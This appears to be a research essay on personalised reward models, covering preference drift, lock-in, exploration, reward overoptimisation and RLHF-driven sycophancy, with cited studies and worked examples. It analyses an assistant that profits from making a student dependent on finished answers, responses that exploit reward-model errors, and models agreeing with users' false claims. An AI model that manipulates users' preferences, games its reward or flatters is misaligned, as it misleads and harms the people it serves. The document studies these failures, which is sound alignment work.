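Weaker forgetting makes the estimate steadier but slower to reflect a change. Suppose Mara has a long history and her rate of choosing the short answer drops overnight from 80% to 20%. After m new comparisons, the old ones still have a share γ^m of the weight, so the estimated rate is on average 0.2 + 0.6 · γ^m.

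| γ | Effective sample | Standard error while her rate is 80% | New comparisons until the average estimate falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 | 13 points | 4 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 9 points | 7 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 6 points | 14 |
| 0.98 | 99 | 4 points | 35 |

For gradual drift, the best value of 1 − γ is roughly the typical change in taste per comparison divided by the noise in one comparison. If Mara's rate drifts by about 2 percentage points per comparison and the noise is 40 points, the ratio is 0.05 and the best γ is 0.95. Even with that γ, the estimate is typically off by 9 points no matter how many comparisons she makes, which is about as accurate as an estimate from twenty comparisons by someone whose taste never changed. A developer also has to know how fast tastes drift, and can't estimate that from ten choices by one person.

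### A changed mind, a new context or a slip

Software could instead keep all the old data until there is evidence of a change. Suppose Mara, who normally picks the short answer 80% of the time, picks three long answers in a row. The probability of that is 0.8% if her taste is the same and 51% if her rate has dropped to 20%, so the three choices are 64 times as likely if she has changed. But if the chance of a change just before those choices was 1%, the probability that she has changed is still only 39%. A fourth long answer would raise it to 72%.

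An alarm that goes off when she picks three long answers in a row would detect such a large change after about five comparisons on average. If her rate had dropped only to 50%, it would take about 14. The alarm would also go off for about one in eight people whose taste hadn't changed, if they had an 80% rate and made PRISM's 22 comparisons.

These figures leave out a third explanation. The three questions may all have been about her exam, while she still wants short answers at work. A new context would lead to the same three choices as a changed mind, and the software can't tell which happened until she asks about work again. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with all of these complications. Kate's assistant learns that she likes Coke, then brings her one when she is sleepy and would rather have tea. It learns this exception,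 but the next time she is sleepy, she has switched to coffee.

### Changing tastes in film ratings

Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, tried several forgetting factors on more than 100 million dated ratings by Netflix subscribers. Predictions improved as the forgetting became weaker and were best with none. Subscribers' tastes changed, but many old preferences persisted, and old ratings also helped the software learn which films appeal to the same people.

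Koren kept all the data and modelled the change instead. In his model, the amount by which a subscriber's ratings on day t differ from the average has three parts:

b(t) = b + α · dev(t) + b_t

The first part is permanent, the second is a gradual trend, where dev(t) grows with the number of days from the subscriber's average rating date, and the third applies to a single day. The table shows the prediction error (RMSE) in stars for a simple model that ignores which films suit which people.

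| What can change over time | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9799 |
| Each film's popularity | 0.9771 |
| Also a gradual trend for each subscriber | 0.9731 |
| Also an effect for each subscriber on each day | 0.9605 |

Modeling the one-day effects reduced the error about three times as much as modeling the gradual trends. Koren suggests these one-day effects may reflect the subscriber's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or another member of the household using the account. A forgetting factor works badly for such effects because it gives the most weight to the latest day's mood.

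Part of this gain would not carry over to reward models, because the table measures changes in how generously people rate, and comparisons between two answers cancel out generosity. But Koren also let subscribers' tastes vary over time. A model that included both kinds of change had an error of 0.8971 with only 10 numbers describing each film and each subscriber, lower than the 0.9009 of an unchanging model that used 200.

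His second model suggests a compromise for factorised rewards. It learned the relationships between films from all the ratings equally, but reduced the influence of a subscriber's old ratings on new predictions, at a rate learned for each subscriber. A developer could similarly learn the base reward functions from everyone's full history and discount old feedback only when estimating the user weights.

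### How much repetition is enough?

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a test of personal assistants, sets thresholds for when repeated behaviour counts as a preference. It uses 200 user histories built from more than a million social-media reactions. An explicit reaction that supports a preference counts as one point, and an implicit one as half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, while a short-term interest, such as planning a trip, needs only three. The test treats an isolated contradiction as noise, but a repeated one can count as a change in preference.

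Those users averaged more than 4,000 reactions in 30 days. A PRISM participant's 22 comparisons would barely pass the threshold for one lasting preference, even if nearly all supported it. The thresholds are also conventions that suited this dataset. Each user is a blend of about ten anonymised people, so nobody can ask a user whether the rules identified their preferences correctly.

A developer can also select which new data to learn from. Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, give each user an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a language model. When the user writes something new, the software calculates

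drift score = −log(p_adapted / p_base) + log p_base

Here p_base is the probability of the text under the original model, and p_adapted is its probability with the user's adapter, both averaged over tokens on the log scale. The first term is high when the adapter has not yet learned this kind of writing. The second term is low for garbled text, which would otherwise look new. The adapter then trains only on the highest-scoring 30% of texts.

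The test used the real writing histories of 100 researchers and 100 Amazon reviewers, with each history split into five periods. The table shows the word overlap (ROUGE-1) between the adapted model's text and what the person wrote next.

| Texts used for each update | Research abstracts | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| Lowest-scoring 30% | 0.284 | 0.309 |
| Random 30% | 0.312 | 0.312 |
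| Highest-scoring 30% | 0.324 | 0.313 |

Selecting by drift score helped with abstracts, but random selection worked almost as well for reviews. The writing changed over the five periods by about two to seven times as much as random samples from the same person's history differed from each other. But a researcher who moves to a new field uses new words, and their taste in writing may stay the same. Kim and Kim acknowledge that an abrupt change of topic can produce "false drift".

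### Asking first and accepting corrections

An assistant can also ask the user. Liang and colleagues tested agents that store notes about each user's preferences. One version could ask a question before acting, another could accept a correction afterwards, and a third could do both. Language models played 40 users giving household tasks to a robot. For another 20 users, who were shopping online, language models answered the agent's questions and fixed rules generated the corrections. After a first round of learning and testing, the researchers changed the users' preferences, let the agents learn again, and ran a second test. The agents received no feedback during either test. The table shows the percentage of tasks they completed correctly in each.

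| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Accepts corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Does both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. Once the question-asking agent had a clear note about a preference, it stopped asking, so it could not discover that the note was out of date. A system that learns a reward model can fail in the same way if it requests feedback only when the model's estimate is uncertain.

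Liang and colleagues also prove that, if instructions are otherwise unambiguous, an agent that updates its memory after the first error makes at most about one mistake per change of preference. Without corrections, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of tasks. The proof assumes that each correction reveals the right action. "I like Sprite now" does, but a thumbs-down on a short answer doesn't reveal whether Mara wanted a longer answer, a simpler one or a different fact.

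Ordinary follow-up messages often contain more detail than a thumbs-down. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use them to train the language model directly. After a follow-up, the software calculates how much each token of the original answer would have gained or lost in probability if the model had seen that message first:

advantage = log π(token | prompt, follow-up) − log π(token | prompt)

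Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If Mara asks for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" get a large negative advantage. In the researchers' examples, the advantages were close to zero when the follow-up was about something else, so an unrelated question should do little harm.

In one test, a simulated user preferred concise, casual summaries for 250 interactions and then switched to detailed, professional ones. The model quickly reversed what it had learned. In another test, the model learned three compatible preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each, and kept the earlier ones. Real users send fewer and less consistent complaints, and they may want a formal email without wanting formal answers in general.

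Preferences can also disappear without any complaint. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 56 simulated customers whose preferences appear, change or lapse between tasks. Agents can infer these preferences only from conversations and logs of browsing and orders, which also contain irrelevant activity. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without extended reasoning, completed 46% of tasks when it could read the full history and 43% when it kept its own notes. The score covers every part of the task, so it doesn't show how many failures came from missed changes.

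### How a learner locks on to the worse option

An assistant mostly receives feedback on the answers it gives, so an early mistake can persist even when the person's taste never changes.

Suppose style A pleases a person 60% of the time and style B 80%. The assistant tries each once, then always uses the style with the higher average so far. In 12% of cases (0.6 × 0.2), A succeeds and B fails. B's average is then zero and A's can never fall that low, so the assistant uses A permanently. All further feedback is about A, so it can't correct the mistake about B. Other results can also make the assistant settle on A permanently, but only after more bad luck.

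A prior based on other people's feedback can help. Suppose that feedback suggests each style pleases a person about 70% of the time, and it counts as much as ten trials. The prior is then a Beta(7, 3) distribution, equivalent to starting each style with seven successes and three failures. After one failure, B's estimate is 7/11, or 0.64. After one success, A's estimate is 8/11, or 0.73, so the assistant uses A. But A pleases this person only 60% of the time, so its estimate moves towards 0.60. If its successes arrive at exactly that rate, A's estimate falls below B's after about 28 more replies, and the assistant tries B again.

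This rescue can fail in several ways. If B also fails its second trial, which happens 20% of the time, its estimate drops to 7/12, or 0.58. A's estimate is moving towards 0.60, so the system may never choose B again. The same can happen after a single failure if A pleases the person 65% of the time, because A's estimate then stays above 0.64. A weaker or more pessimistic prior also protects B less. With Beta(5, 5), one failure lowers B's estimate to 0.45.

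The prior is least helpful to people with unusual tastes. Suppose most users like long answers only 40% of the time, but Jonas likes them 80% of the time and short ones 60%. The assistant's estimate for long answers starts at the prior's 0.4, and its estimate for short answers settles near 0.6, so it will probably never show him a long one. Earlier, shrinkage made Jonas look indifferent when he had chosen between short and long answers, but here the prior can prevent him from making those choices.

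### Feedback loops in recommender systems

Recommendation services have the same problem on a large scale. Koren cites an estimate that Netflix's own suggestions led to 60% of its rentals, so the ratings used to train the system depended heavily on its earlier suggestions.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop with communities of 100 users. Every user had fixed tastes and chose one item per round, influenced by how much they expected to like it and how high it was on the recommendation list. The researchers compared four common recommendation methods with random suggestions and with an ideal system that had access to everyone's true tastes. They trained each method either once, after 50 rounds, or in every round after the tenth.

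The study measured how similar users' behaviour became by calculating the overlap between the items chosen by each user and by the most similar other user. After a single training, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the level under the ideal system. With repeated training, all four methods raised it above that level, and it kept rising without a matching gain in how much users liked what they chose. Users who benefited less from the system tended to be those whose behaviour had become most like someone else's. One likely reason is that the shared dimensions described their tastes poorly.

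The simulation shows that retraining can make users' behaviour more alike even when their tastes don't change. It can't show how strong this effect is on real services, where people also find things through friends, searches and other sites. The simulated users saw some new items chosen at random, but they could not leave or complain. The Twitter experiment doesn't measure this either, because it did not follow people's tastes over time.

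The feedback loop also distorts tests. Chaney and colleagues point out that data collected by one recommender favour similar recommenders. If an assistant has mostly shown short answers, a test set drawn from its logs will contain few choices that could reveal a preference for long ones. A reward model that misses this preference will therefore still score well.

### Lock-in after a change of taste

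Lock-in is especially harmful after drift, because the person may now want an option that the assistant was right to drop earlier. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) demonstrates this with a system that writes personal summaries of product reviews. The system divides review sentences into ten themes, such as packaging or effects on the skin, and estimates how much each theme matters to the user. The user scores each summary. A score above their recent average raises the weights of the themes in that summary, and a score below it lowers them.

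The researchers compared a deterministic and a randomised way of selecting sentences. The deterministic version always took the highest-scoring sentences under the current estimate, with a penalty for repetition. The randomised version added noise to the scores, so lower-ranked sentences sometimes appeared. When a simulated user's interest shifted from one theme to another, both versions reacted late. The randomised version then recovered, but the deterministic one recovered only weakly, probably because it showed too little of the new theme to learn that the user liked it.

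The advantage of randomising depended on the number of themes. In another test, Roy and colleagues measured how far learning from feedback improved the match between the selected sentences and the user's tastes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Themes | Improvement with randomised selection | Improvement with deterministic selection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
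| 15 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With 15 or more themes, the two versions were about equal, so the result at ten themes may partly depend on how the software happened to divide the sentences. When tastes were stable, nearly deterministic selection did slightly better than the normal randomised version (0.400 against 0.398 on a measure of usefulness). All the feedback in these tests came from simulated users.

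The design also makes it harder for the assistant to track late changes in preferences. As the user gives more feedback, the assistant's choices become less random and its updates get smaller. This suits someone whose tastes are settled, but if a user's tastes change after a year, the assistant will be slow to learn the new ones.

### When the assistant changes the preference

Besides affecting what the software learns, the loop can change the person's preferences, because people often come to like what they are used to.

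In a simple model of this, Mara starts with one point of liking each for short and long answers, and each answer she receives adds a point for its style. If the assistant shows each style in proportion to her current liking, the long-run share of her points that go to short answers is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0% and 100%. Half of people who start like her would end up below 25% or above 75% by chance. If the assistant always shows the style she currently likes more, the first answer determines which style she ends up preferring, and her liking for that style approaches 100%.

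Real tastes are more stable than this, but the example shows why accurate predictions don't prove that personalisation is working. As Mara's taste becomes more extreme, her choices become easier to predict, so the reward model's accuracy rises.

A system that plans ahead can also gain by changing Mara's taste. Suppose she is studying. In January, she rates explanations that help her solve a problem herself at 7 out of 10 and finished answers at 5. If she gets explanations all year, her ratings stay the same. If she gets finished answers, she comes to depend on them after three months, and from then on she rates finished answers at 9 and explanations at 3. The table adds up twelve monthly ratings.

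| Tastes used for the ratings | Explanations all year | Finished answers all year |
|---|---|---|
| Those she had in January | 84 | 60 |
| Those she has each month | 84 | 96 |
| Those she would have in December after finished answers | 36 | 108 |

A system trained to maximise Mara's ratings as she gives them would choose finished answers, because 96 is more than 84. It would accept three poor months in exchange for making her easier to please. More data, a better prior or a stronger penalty would not change this, because the reward model in this example already predicts exactly what she likes in every month.

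Using her January tastes removes the incentive to change her, but it also ignores changes she would welcome. Someone who learns statistics may come to prefer technical answers, and an assistant that kept simplifying everything would serve her badly. Using her December tastes is worse, because any influence that makes her like the result would count as good.

Another possibility is to serve the preferences Mara would have had without the assistant, but nobody can observe those because she has already used it. This rule would also prevent the assistant from helping her develop a new interest, even if she asked. Asking her which changes she approves of is more promising, but her answer may differ between January and December.

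We can use statistics to estimate what each version of Mara wants and how likely each change is, but not to decide which version should count, because the versions disagree about what a good outcome is. Someone has to choose, preferably Mara herself, before the assistant has had much influence on her.

### What exploration costs the person

To escape lock-in, an assistant has to explore, which means giving some answers that it doesn't expect to be the best. Suppose the assistant has correctly learned that style B pleases someone 80% of the time, but it still uses style A, which pleases them 60% of the time, for one reply in ten. Over 300 replies, that means about six more disappointing answers. Being locked on to A would mean 60 more. With a 12% risk of lock-in, the expected number from lock-in is about seven, so exploration adds nearly as many disappointing answers as it could prevent over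 this period. Most people would also get the extra disappointing answers even though their assistant would not have locked on to A without exploration.

Exploring less often gives the person fewer replies in a style they may dislike, but the assistant takes longer to learn whether their taste has changed. If it uses the neglected style in one reply out of ten, it needs about 100 replies to try that style ten times. At one in fifty, it needs about 500, and the person's taste may have changed again by then.

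Thompson sampling explores mainly where the estimates are uncertain. The software draws a random value for each style from that style's current distribution and uses the style with the higher value. In the earlier example, where A had one success and B one failure under the Beta(7, 3) prior, it would try B next 31% of the time. That share would shrink if B kept failing, but it would never reach zero. In a simulation with only three users, Thompson sampling averaged a score of 0.696 over the last fifth of the interactions, about the same as the 0.701 for PREFER's own method.

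The risk also depends on what the assistant varies. A correct answer in an unfamiliar format may be slightly annoying, whereas a less accurate one can do real harm, so developers should experiment only with differences that are safe to get wrong. An assistant could also give Mara a short answer and offer a longer one, so she can still choose it, although ignoring the offer is as ambiguous as any other silence.

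Random choices are more useful if the software records the probability of each one, because a developer can later use these probabilities for propensity weighting. Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary test that weighting could make users less alike and serve them better, and they recommend at least logging what the system was recommending. Most chat records lack these probabilities. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to accept a biased approximation when they trained on old conversations, because the published data don't include the original models' token probabilities.

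Logging doesn't lower the quality of the user's answers, but it can't replace exploration, because weighting can't recover her reactions to answers that the assistant never gives. One person's data also remain noisy. An estimate of how often she likes long answers, based on ten chosen at random, would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

Randomising across people can reveal whether an assistant changes their tastes. A developer could give one group mostly short answers and another a balanced mix for several months, then let both groups choose between short and long ones. If tastes vary as in the earlier population and everyone makes 22 comparisons, about 150 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift. But the participants would have to agree to an experiment that may alter their tastes.

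## What goes wrong when an assistant is optimised against the estimate?

An error in a reward model does little harm if the assistant uses the score only to describe a response. It matters much more when the assistant searches for the response with the highest score, because the search favours responses whose scores are mistakenly high.

Suppose an assistant writes 16 responses to one of Mara's questions. Their true rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error to each:

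score = true reward + error

If both parts are normally distributed and the error has variance σ², the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²). The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the winning score averages 1.77 · √(1 + σ²). The true reward accounts for a share 1/(1 + σ²) of the variance in the scores, and on average it makes up the same share of any particular score:

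expected true reward of the winner = winning score / (1 + σ²)

| Responses to choose from | Winning score, σ² = 1 | Its true reward | Winning score, σ² = 4 | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 2.30 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.95 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

With a perfect reward model, choosing the best of 16 responses would gain 1.77. With an error variance of 4, the chosen response has a higher estimated reward than it did with a variance of 1 but a lower true reward, and the assistant would need about 230 responses to reach a true reward of 1.25. The true reward still rises in every column. If errors are independent and normal, choosing from more responses wastes computation and inflates expectations, but it doesn't lower the true reward.

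### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will on average be worth less than its estimate. If three projects are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average.

The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure for true values one standard error apart from 0.22 to 0.54. At that separation, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

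Requiring evidence of improvement doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the assistant tries a new style on Mara and keeps it only if her measured approval goes up. If the style actually lowers her approval by one point, and the measurement has a standard error of one point, the style will still look better 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average error in such cases as 1.53 points, so a style that passes the test appears, on average, to raise her approval by 0.53 points when it actually lowers it by one.

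To correct this, Smith and Winkler replace each estimate with its posterior mean, an approach they call "disciplined skepticism". This is the same partial pooling that shrank Mara's estimate. In the example with equal variances, it halves every score, so the winner's score falls from 2.50 to 1.25, which is what she gets on average.

Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the assistant picks the same response. Using posterior means changes the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others. A score of 3 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.6, while a score of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.5 shrinks to 1.0, so the assistant picks the second response.

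The correction also depends on the prior. If the error variance is 1 and the responses' true rewards have a variance of 0.25, but the software assumes 1 for both, it will predict an average true reward of 0.99 for the highest-scoring of 16 responses. The actual average is 0.39. Even a prior that is right for the population can give the wrong correction for someone like Jonas.

After ten comparisons, Jonas's pooled estimate averaged 0.01 in favour of short answers, although he prefers long ones. His estimate has the wrong sign about half the time. Best-of-N sampling ignores the size of the weight, so even a weight this small can do harm. Suppose 16 responses vary in brevity with a standard deviation of one unit, where a unit is the gap between the short and long answers he compared. If his estimated weight is 0.01, the assistant returns the shortest response, just as it would for a weight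 of 10. Jonas loses 1.77 points on average compared with a random pick, and with 1,000 responses he would lose 3.24.

### When harder selection does harm

The errors in Jonas's scores all come from the same wrong weight, so they aren't independent. They grow as responses get shorter, and selection favours shorter responses. Liu and colleagues say that a reward model has to stay reliable on the responses optimisation will reach, which accuracy on existing judgements doesn't guarantee. The size of the error matters less than which responses it favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score does no damage, because the ranking stays the same.

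Rare, large errors also cause harm. Suppose one response in 100 has a true reward of −2 but a flaw that earns it a score of 10, such as the one-word reply that wins when the model rewards every word removed. The model scores all other responses perfectly. As the number of responses grows, the winning score keeps rising, but the average true reward rises from 0.91 for the best of 4 to 1.21 for the best of 16, then falls to −0.35 for the best of 100 and −2.00 for the best of 1,000.

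Even normal errors can produce this pattern if bad responses have a wider spread of scores than good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates the number of samples at which the best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring right one:

N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 · (σ_w − σ_c)²) )

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If correct answers score one point higher on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, N* is about 3,000. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, N* drops to about 7. The paper is about problems with checkable answers, but an individual reward model could have the same problem. A model fitted without a strong penalty makes its largest errors on responses unlike any the person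 has judged, so high scores will tend to come from those responses.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when developers train a language model with a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, the result depends on how common extreme errors in the reward estimate are. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit. If they are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and being no more useful. It only has to produce a response with an error of t in a fraction c/t of cases. That adds about c to the average score, and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

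Their tests on two public reward models mostly suggested light tails. They also searched for the token sequences that one of these models scored highest. Using the best one in 1% of replies would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They caution that real errors are probably not independent of the true reward, so light tails don't guarantee a good outcome. Best-of-N has some built-in protection because it can make a response at most N times as common. For example, a response that the language model writes once in a million will appear at most 16 times in a million under best-of-16.

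### Few comparisons support little optimisation

In practice, people can't judge enough responses to trace the whole curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model as the "gold" judge. It labelled comparisons, they trained smaller reward models on those labels, and they then checked how the gold reward changed as they optimised against the smaller models. For best-of-n sampling, the gain followed

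R = d · (α − β · d), where d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The coefficient α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the reward model's failures reduce that gain. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond d = α/β the assistant does worse than with no optimisation. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

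More training data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times gave no improvement. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Someone with 22 comparisons is far below that threshold, so there is no point in optimising against a neural reward model trained from scratch on that person's choices. The experiment doesn't cover models that estimate only six user weights, which need far less data.

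Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise this limit, and it risks overoptimisation.

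For Mara's ten comparisons, the logarithm is 3.0 if every response she judged is relevant to her next question (p = 1), which corresponds to choosing the best of about 56 responses. If only a tenth are relevant, it is 1.1, or the best of about 7. These are upper limits on how much optimisation is useful, and it may stop helping before it reaches them. They also leave out whatever a shared prior contributes.

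The largest possible gain grows very slowly with more data. With p = 1, going from 10 comparisons to 300,000 only about doubles it, from 2.5 to 5.2 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues tested this prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain closely followed √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well. Even the smallest of these datasets has 27 times as many comparisons as a PRISM participant provides. They also used the gold model to find the best N, whereas a developer would have to ask the person. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes deciding how far to select by checking true quality on an audit set of scored responses, but for one person such a set could use up most of the judgements they are willing to give.

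### Lower confidence bounds

A cautious assistant can subtract something from the score of any response it is unsure about. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-N by choosing the response with the highest

lower bound = estimated reward − λ · uncertainty

This works if the uncertainty is small for typical responses and large for unusual ones that score highly because of errors in the estimated reward. Comparisons don't reveal the absolute level of a reward, so for one person it makes sense to apply the bound to the predicted gain over the assistant's default answer.

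Mara's pooled weight for short answers was 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.42. With λ = 2, the lower bound on her gain from an answer one unit shorter is −0.09, so the assistant keeps its default length. If she went on choosing the short answer 80% of the time, the assistant would start shortening answers after 14 comparisons. Someone who chooses it 60% of the time would need 77 comparisons. A cautious assistant therefore gives people with mild preferences or little history the default, whatever it is.

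In return, the bound handles confounding sensibly. If all the short answers Mara has judged were also informal, it favours another short, informal answer over a short, formal one, because she has never judged an answer of that kind.

The method needs a trustworthy measure of uncertainty, which ordinary reward models don't provide. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose estimating a whole distribution of rewards for each response and optimising

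cautious reward = −τ · log E[e^(−r/τ)]

where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. For a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, this equals m − v/(2τ). Mara's predicted gain of 0.75 becomes 0.66 with τ = 1 and −0.14 with τ = 0.1, so the weaker the penalty, the more cautious the estimate.

### Ensembles

Developers often measure uncertainty by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. Averaging the models also cancels some of their error. If four models have independent errors, each with a variance of 4, their average has an error variance of 1. Using that average instead of a single model to pick the highest-scoring of 16 responses raises the expected true reward of the pick from 0.79 to 1.25. If half of the error variance is common to all four models, the expected true reward rises only to 0.94.

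Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it, because all the members made similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members had been pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in the final training. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that if the members' errors are unbiased, they average out as the ensemble grows and performance approaches that of the true reward, but errors the members share remain.

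For one person, most of the error is shared, because every member of the ensemble learns from the same few choices. A developer could give each member a random resample of Mara's ten comparisons, and the spread of their estimates would roughly show her standard error. But their average would stay near 1.39 and keep any chance error in her original choices. If she had picked the short answer all ten times, every resample would contain ten short answers, and the members' estimates would show no spread. Using an ensemble also multiplies the computation for each user.

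### Staying close to the reference model

The KL penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting model without trying to find out where the reward model is wrong. The best policy under the penalty is

π(response) ∝ π_ref(response) · e^(r/τ)

Unlike best-of-N, optimising with a KL penalty depends on the size of the reward. If brevity follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a weight of θ makes answers shorter by θ/τ units on average. With τ = 1, Jonas's mistaken weight of 0.01 shortens his answers by 0.01 units, compared with 1.77 under best-of-N. For a person with little data, a shrunken estimate is much safer with a KL penalty than with best-of-N.

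The cost falls on people who want something unusual. Suppose Mara likes answers laid out as tables, and the reference model writes one in 1,000 that way. An estimated advantage of 1.39 with τ = 1 multiplies the odds by four, so she gets a table 0.4% of the time. To get one half the time, she would need an estimated advantage of 6.9, which ten choices could never justify. The penalty treats a rare response that she would love exactly like a rare response that exploits an error. (Best-of-16 does little better here, since only 1.6% of batches would contain a table.)

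How well the penalty works is uncertain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the loss from using an estimated reward instead of the true one can grow exponentially with the size of the errors and with 1/τ, which is a strong argument against weak penalties. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. At any distance from the starting model, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

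### When agreement earns the reward

None of these methods removes an error in the feedback itself. Sycophancy is the clearest example. If Mara has misremembered a formula and rates the answer that confirms it above the one that corrects it, a reward model that learns to score confirmation higher has predicted her choice correctly, and more comparisons would only increase the confidence of that prediction.

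Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how optimisation turns a slight tilt of this kind into a habit. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a language model against a reward model. They prove that best-of-N changes the rate of any behaviour g by

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is a response's rank by reward, from 0 to 1, among the language model's usual responses. As N grows, only responses near the top count, so a behaviour becomes more common if it is overrepresented there.

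Suppose 20% of an assistant's responses go along with Mara's wrong formula, and the reward model scores them half a standard deviation higher on average than those that correct it. With the same reward model throughout, best-of-16 sampling raises the share she sees to about 37%, best-of-100 to 46% and best-of-1,000 to 55%.

To find out how common such a tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored the responses with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Increasing N in best-of-N sampling made the language model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

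They also conjecture that the tilt is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person may share the misconception. They haven't tested this, but it matters here because an individual reward model learns almost entirely from one person's judgments of answers to their own questions.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) reached a milder conclusion about human feedback in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They graded responses in three public datasets by how strongly they validated the user. The table shows how often the preferred response was more validating than the rejected one, minus how often it was less validating.

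| Dataset | All claims | False claims on moral or interpersonal matters |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users voting on their own chats) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally validating, and the preference for validation was often strongest where the user was right. This weakens the theory that people simply reward flattery. It doesn't contradict Shapira and colleagues, whose mechanism requires only a bias on some questions and enough optimisation to amplify it. The large figure for false moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits their conjecture about people who judge their own prompts, but the datasets also differ in instructions, questions and models.

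Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect when they gave assistants information about their users. They built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages from synthetic users, each written to elicit agreement when the assistant should object or qualify. They sent the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. A matching profile placed directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

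Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the effect. The effect of the matching profile fell to 3.87 points when a long technical conversation separated it from the message. The test involved no reward model and no training on the user's feedback, but it shows that a description of the person is enough to increase sycophancy in existing models. Because the users were synthetic and the messages were designed to elicit sycophancy, the 7-point figure is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

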